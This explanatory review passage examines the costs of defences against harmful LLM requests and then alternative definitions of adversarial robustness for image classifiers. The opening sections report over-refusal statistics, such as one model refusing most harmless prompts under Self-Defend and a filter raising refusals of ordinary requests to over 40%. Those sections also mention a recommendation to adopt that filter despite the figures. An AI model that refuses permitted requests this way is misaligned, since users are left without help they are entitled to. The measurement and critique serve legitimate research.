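In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured such costs for eleven defences on six open models. Self-Defend, in which the model examines the request before answering, was the most effective at blocking unsafe requests. The table shows results for three of the models with and without Self-Defend. The safe prompts come from XSTest, which includes harmless prompts with sensitive words, and the maths questions come from GSM8K, a set of multi-step problems.

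| Model | Unsafe requests accepted | Safe prompts refused | Maths questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5% → 1.5% | 4.8% → 17.2% | 81% → 81% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% → 1.0% | 0.4% → 80.8% | 55% → 1% |
| Qwen2 7B | 15.0% → 0.5% | 8.0% → 52.4% | 80% → 50% |

The loss in performance varies greatly between models. With Self-Defend, Mistral also refused 67.7% of ordinary user requests, so its maths score probably collapsed more because of refusals than because of lost ability. The unsafe requests in this test weren't designed to get around a defence, so the first column doesn't measure robustness to attacks.

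A defence can leave benchmark scores unchanged and still make a chatbot much less useful. One of the eleven defences, a filter that rejects statistically unusual text, had no effect on maths accuracy in the three models above. But with this filter, all six models refused between 43% and 45% of ordinary user requests, up from less than 3%. Zhang and colleagues still recommend the filter as a default for general-purpose assistants, which is hard to reconcile with their refusal figures.

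SmoothLLM is the closest of the eleven to a defence for image classifiers. Like randomised smoothing, it runs the model on several randomly altered copies of the input and combines the results. Llama's refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose only from 4.8% to 5.2%, but maths accuracy fell from 81% to 55%. Random changes to a maths problem can easily remove information needed to solve it, much as strong noise hides the details of a photograph.

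None of the eleven defences retrains the model to resist attacks, so the extra refusals aren't evidence about adversarial training. The same is true of steering, which alters a model's internal activations while it answers. In *Constitutional adapters* (2026), the steering defences raised refusals of harmless prompts by 10 to 18 percentage points. Scores on general knowledge and maths hardly changed, but the models completed fewer coding and tool-use tasks. Control versions of the steering sharply reduced refusals and made attacks more successful.

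Applying a defence only to suspicious prompts may avoid much of the loss in accuracy on ordinary ones. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a defence that steers the model only when a detector flags the prompt. It reduced the success rate of one type of attack from 98.2% to 3.3%. On the Falcon-Mamba model, accuracy stayed at 47.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and at 29.7% on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers. The detector never flagged an MMLU question, but exam questions rarely resemble harmful requests. Harmless prompts with alarming words, like those in XSTest, would test the detector harder.

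## Would a different definition of robustness remove the trade-off?

A different definition would remove part of the trade-off. When an edit within the budget changes the true label, robust accuracy penalises a classifier for correctly changing its answer. Several proposed definitions avoid this, and under some of them the most accurate classifier is also the most robust. But these results mostly describe the best possible classifier, and finding it would still require enough data.

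### Constant predictions and correct predictions

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) compares two definitions of robustness. Here h is the classifier, c is the true labelling rule, and z is any input within the budget around x.

constant prediction: h fails at x if h(z) ≠ c(x) for some z

correct prediction: h fails at x if h(z) ≠ c(z) for some z

Robust accuracy follows the constant-prediction definition. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) also describes a version that compares the model's prediction on the perturbed input, h(z), with its prediction on the original input, h(x), so it needs no true labels.

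Suppose that inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and that the true label is "low" below 0.5 and "high" from 0.5 upwards. With a budget of 0.2, an attacker can move an input at 0.4 anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6. A classifier that follows the true rule labels 0.4 "low" and 0.55 "high". It fails the constant-prediction definition because its prediction changes within that range, but passes the correct-prediction definition because all its predictions there are correct. A classifier that switches at 0.7 has the opposite results at this input, because it labels the whole range "low", including the part where the true label is "high".

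If the inputs are spread evenly, the true rule fails the constant-prediction test for the 40% of inputs between 0.3 and 0.7. With a budget of 0.3, it fails for 60%, while a classifier that always answers "low" fails for only 50%. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes the extreme case, in which the attacker can reach every input. The best classifier is then a constant one under the constant-prediction definition and the true rule under the other definition.

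The correct-prediction definition requires the true label of every altered input, and ordinary data may not contain this information. Gourdeau and colleagues give an example in which inputs are strings of bits and the first two bits are always equal in the data. The true rule could output either the first bit or the second. The two rules agree on every example, so a learner can't tell which is true, but they disagree once one of those bits is flipped. Whatever the learner does, its robust error averages at least 50% over the two rules, even with unlimited data. The cleaned dataset in the artificial task of Tramèr and colleagues causes a similar problem, because two features nearly always agree and only one determines the true label.

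Gourdeau and colleagues also prove that if an attacker can flip one bit, and nothing is assumed about how the data are distributed, a learner can efficiently learn only the most trivial sets of rules under the correct-prediction definition. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) notes, however, that if the data cover every possible input, learning the true rule exactly also gives robustness. It also helps if the learner can ask for the labels of inputs it chooses. For images, this would mean asking people to label edited pictures, as Rauter and colleagues did for 500 digits.

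### Comparing with a reference classifier

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, use a reference classifier g, such as human vision, to decide which perturbations count. A perturbation δ within the budget is adversarial for a classifier f only if all three of these conditions hold:

- f(x) = g(x), so f was right before the attack.
- g(x + δ) = g(x), so the true label hasn't changed.
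- f(x + δ) ≠ g(x), so f is now wrong.

Training then minimises the standard error plus λ times the share of inputs with an adversarial perturbation. Suggala and colleagues prove that if g is the most accurate classifier possible, every solution is as accurate as g, however large λ is. Under the usual definition, this is guaranteed only if at least one of the most accurate classifiers never changes its prediction within the budget. Otherwise, a large enough λ lowers standard accuracy.

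They illustrate the usual definition with points in two squares separated by a gap of width 2. Each square has its own majority label, shared by 70% of its points, so no classifier can have an error below 30%. Linear classifiers trained on 100,000 points stayed at 30% error for budgets up to 1, half the width of the gap, but could have higher error at larger budgets. The experiment supports the condition on the budget but doesn't test the new objective, for which the paper has no training algorithm.

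The new definition also does little to penalize excessive invariance. In the example with numbers, it ignores every perturbation that takes the input at 0.4 past the true boundary at 0.5. The classifier that switches at 0.7 therefore counts as robust at 0.4, although it gives the wrong answer at 0.55. That mistake adds to its standard error only if inputs like 0.55 occur in ordinary data, and edited digits generally don't.

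Whether the trade-off disappears also depends on the choice of g. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, the most accurate classifier relies mainly on thousands of weak features, which a small attack can reverse. If that classifier is g, the attack changes the "true" label and no longer counts as adversarial. If g instead represents people who notice only the strong feature, the attack leaves the true label unchanged and fools the most accurate classifier on almost every input where it had agreed with them. Suggala and colleagues acknowledge that a trade-off returns when g isn't the most accurate classifier. Non-robust features in photographs may create this situation, since they help networks predict labels but people don't see them.

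Even without a trade-off, ordinary training may not produce a robust classifier. When data vary in only a few directions, many classifiers can be equally accurate but differ in how perturbations in the other directions change their predictions. Suggala and colleagues prove that, in one such task, ordinary training finds a classifier with the highest possible accuracy that an attacker can fool on at least 95% of inputs under the new definition.

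### A different radius for each input

No single perturbation radius suits every input, so *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) uses the data to set the radius. It starts with a Bayes predictor, a classifier with the lowest possible standard error. There are usually several, because standard error doesn't depend on how a classifier labels inputs that never occur. The margin-canonical Bayes predictor gives each of those inputs the label of the nearest region of inputs that do occur.

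Under their adaptive robust loss, a classifier h fails at an input x with label y if either of these holds:

- h(x) ≠ y.
- h changes its answer somewhere within the largest ball around x on which the margin-canonical Bayes predictor gives a constant answer.

In the example with numbers, the radius is 0.1 for an input at 0.4 and 0.4 for an input at 0.1. The true rule passes at both. More generally, the margin-canonical Bayes predictor never fails the second condition, so its adaptive robust loss equals its standard error and no classifier can do better. But this definition doesn't penalise a classifier that stays constant well beyond the required radius, so it has the same gap as the definition by Suggala and colleagues.

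Nobody knows the Bayes predictor for real data, so Chowdhury and Urner propose a substitute based on the training set. For each example, they measure the distance ρ to the nearest example with a different label and draw a ball of radius c · ρ around the example. The empirical loss is the share of examples whose ball contains any point that the classifier labels differently from the example. If c is at most one half, balls around examples with different labels can't overlap.

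Their paper uses four points to show why a fixed radius can be unsuitable. Two points with different labels lie 0.2 apart on the left, and two more lie 1.1 apart on the right. With c = 0.5, the radius is 0.1 on the left and 0.55 on the right. A fixed radius would have to be 0.1 or less everywhere to avoid overlaps.

Checking every point in a ball is difficult, so they suggest testing random samples from it, or adding such samples to the training data. They prove that when the true labels are deterministic and c = 0.5, adding the samples still lets a nearest-neighbour classifier reach any desired standard accuracy, given enough data. The theorem does not cover robustness. Its guarantee also requires at least 3 to the power of the number of input values in examples, a number with more than 1,400 digits for CIFAR-10 images. Far fewer examples may be enough in practice, but their experiments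 used only small synthetic datasets.

The substitute can also set the radius too high. The closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are about 54/255 apart in ℓ∞ distance, so with c = 0.5 every radius would be at least 27/255. That is more than three times the budget at which Bartoldson and colleagues found changed labels. On MNIST, the smallest radius would be about 0.37, but edits made by hand within 0.3 changed people's answers for about a quarter of the sampled digits. A smaller c would reduce the problem, but the labels of unedited images aren't enough to determine how small c should be.

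Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) partly answer the objection that the true boundary is unknown in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*. Their target is essentially the same predictor, but each input's robustness region contains every point that is closer to it than to any input of the other class. They prove that the target has the highest possible accuracy even when it must stay constant throughout each region. No equally accurate classifier can have strictly larger regions around every input.

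They also prove that a learner can approach this target without knowing the boundary in advance. A nearest-neighbour classifier does so if the number of neighbours it consults grows faster than the logarithm of the number of examples but more slowly than the number of examples itself. A robust classifier needs more neighbours than one that only has to be accurate, because it has to be right throughout each region. Some kernel classifiers, which give nearby examples more weight, also converge to the target.

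This guarantee applies only in the limit of unlimited data, and the target's labels may still differ from people's on inputs that never occur in the data. For example, an 8 that someone has edited into a 3 may be closer in pixel distance to the original 8 than to any real 3, and the target would then still label it "8". The theorem removes the trade-off for the chosen distance, but it doesn't guarantee that this distance matches human judgments.

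### Changing the target probabilities

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, focus on probabilities instead of labels. Suppose that the true probability of "frog" is 95% for a photograph and 70% for a slightly altered version. Adversarial training pushes the network towards 95% for both. Their self-consistent robust error, SCORE, compares the network's prediction on each altered image with the true probabilities for that same image, so the targets are 95% and 70%:

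usual robust error: E [ max over x′ of D(p(y|x), f(x′)) ]

SCORE: E [ max over x′ of D(p(y|x′), f(x′)) ]

Here p gives the true probabilities, f gives the network's, and D measures their difference. A network that matches the true probabilities everywhere has a SCORE of zero, but its robust error under the usual definition is above zero if those probabilities change within the budget.

Nobody knows p for photographs, and Pang and colleagues found that estimates of the gradients they needed were too noisy for training. They therefore bound SCORE using the usual error. If D is a true distance, the triangle inequality gives

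|usual error − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ usual error + C

where C is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. C doesn't depend on the network, so reducing the usual error at first also reduces the upper bound on SCORE. Once the usual error falls below C, the network is smoother than the truth, and reducing it further raises the lower bound. In a toy example, SCORE began to rise when the usual error reached C, at about 0.12.

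The usual loss is based on KL divergence, which isn't a distance. Pang and colleagues replaced it with squared error, for which a similar bound holds. Plain distances worked less well. A ResNet-18 reached at most 70.02% standard accuracy with ℓ1 distance, compared with 83.38% with squared error.

The next table shows the effect of the replacement at a budget of 8/255, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack. The ResNet-18 results also include a cap on the loss. The WideResNets used a million generated images and a TRADES weight β of 3.

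| Dataset and network | Standard: before → after | Robust: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, PGD training | 82.46% → 82.80% | 48.39% → 49.63% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, TRADES | 81.47% → 83.75% | 49.14% → 49.57% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 85.97% → 88.61% | 60.73% → 61.04% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 86.94% → 89.01% | 63.58% → 63.35% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 59.18% → 63.66% | 30.81% → 31.08% |

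These are useful gains, but the new loss may not be responsible for all of them. With squared error, lowering β from 6 to 3 raised the smaller WideResNet's standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 by two points, from 86.64%, and barely changed its robust accuracy. The experiments don't show how much lowering β would have helped with the original loss. Even the improved network's standard accuracy is more than six points below that of an ordinary WideResNet-28-10.

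The experiments also don't test whether the networks change their predictions when an edit changes the correct label. Pang and colleagues assume that the most likely class stays the same throughout the perturbation budget, so they evaluate their networks with ordinary robust accuracy. Their method addresses overly smooth probabilities, not edits that turn a 3 into a 5. They acknowledge that a trade-off remains with limited data and expect it to disappear as the amount of data grows.

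### Training with individual budgets and perceptual distances

*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) gives each training image its own perturbation budget. The researchers suspected that a uniform budget lowers accuracy because some images are so close to another class that a small perturbation can change what they show. They report higher standard accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with only a marginal drop in robustness.

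According to *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (2023), in each pass through the training data, an image's budget grows by a constant factor if the attack fails and shrinks if it succeeds. Max-margin training, a related method, instead increases each correctly classified image's distance from the decision boundary, up to a maximum, and uses the ordinary loss for misclassified images.

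Both methods measure distance to the network's boundary, which may be far from the boundary people would draw. If a network still predicts 3 after an edit turns a 3 into a 5, the attack fails and the budget grows, which could make the network even more invariant to such edits. The budget shrinks when an invisible pattern changes the network's prediction, even though the true label hasn't changed. Individual budgets can therefore improve standard accuracy without bringing the network's boundary closer to people's.

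More recent methods, including *Robust Alignment*, also rely on the network's responses. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) ranks images by the network's confidence in them and uses the ranking to adjust each image's perturbation budget around a base of 8/255. It also softens the training labels.

Training with a perceptual distance may have a similar weakness. Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, which improved robustness on CIFAR-10, relies on LPIPS distances computed with an adversarially trained network. If that network is insensitive to some meaningful edits, the distance may be too small for them, and a classifier trained with it could become insensitive to them too. Checking for this would require people to label the edited images.

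### Which conflicts remain?

A better definition removes the conflict caused by a budget large enough to cross the true boundary. In the alternating-stripes example of Zhang and colleagues, the perfect classifier has no robust error under the correct-prediction definition. For images, this conflict appears once the budget exceeds ε*(x), the size of the smallest label-changing edit.

Perturbations that change the correct label probably explain only a small part of the standard accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues found changed labels in only a few per cent of the test images, although they checked only their network's mistakes. Standard accuracy also falls at perturbation budgets far too small to change what people see, where the definitions agree.

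Lack of data causes a separate conflict. In the earlier case with 10,000 noisy features, the attack almost never changes the best classifier's answer, so both definitions count it as a real threat, and a classifier trained on one example still fails. Uncertain labels are another obstacle. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) points out that they make the correct-prediction definition especially demanding, because the classifier has to be right about every input within the budget.

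*A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness* (Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen, 2021) defines robustness without reference to accuracy, so a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust. The paper relates robustness to accuracy through a simple bound for random perturbations. For example, if a classifier is 95% accurate, and perturbations change the true label 2% of the time and the prediction 3% of the time, its accuracy on perturbed inputs is at least 90%. This approach makes the rate of label changes a separate quantity that researchers would have to measure, but it doesn't remove any trade-off.

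A fixed security requirement can also preserve the trade-off. If a system must withstand every harmless change of up to 8/255, giving vulnerable images a smaller budget doesn't meet the requirement, and an attacker can target those images. *SORA* reports that N-FGSM, a fast adversarial training method, had a standard accuracy of 87.40% on CIFAR-10 when trained at 4/255 and 79.05% when trained at 8/255. Since few labels seem to change within either budget, most of that eight-point loss would probably remain under any of the definitions that still require protection up to 8/255.
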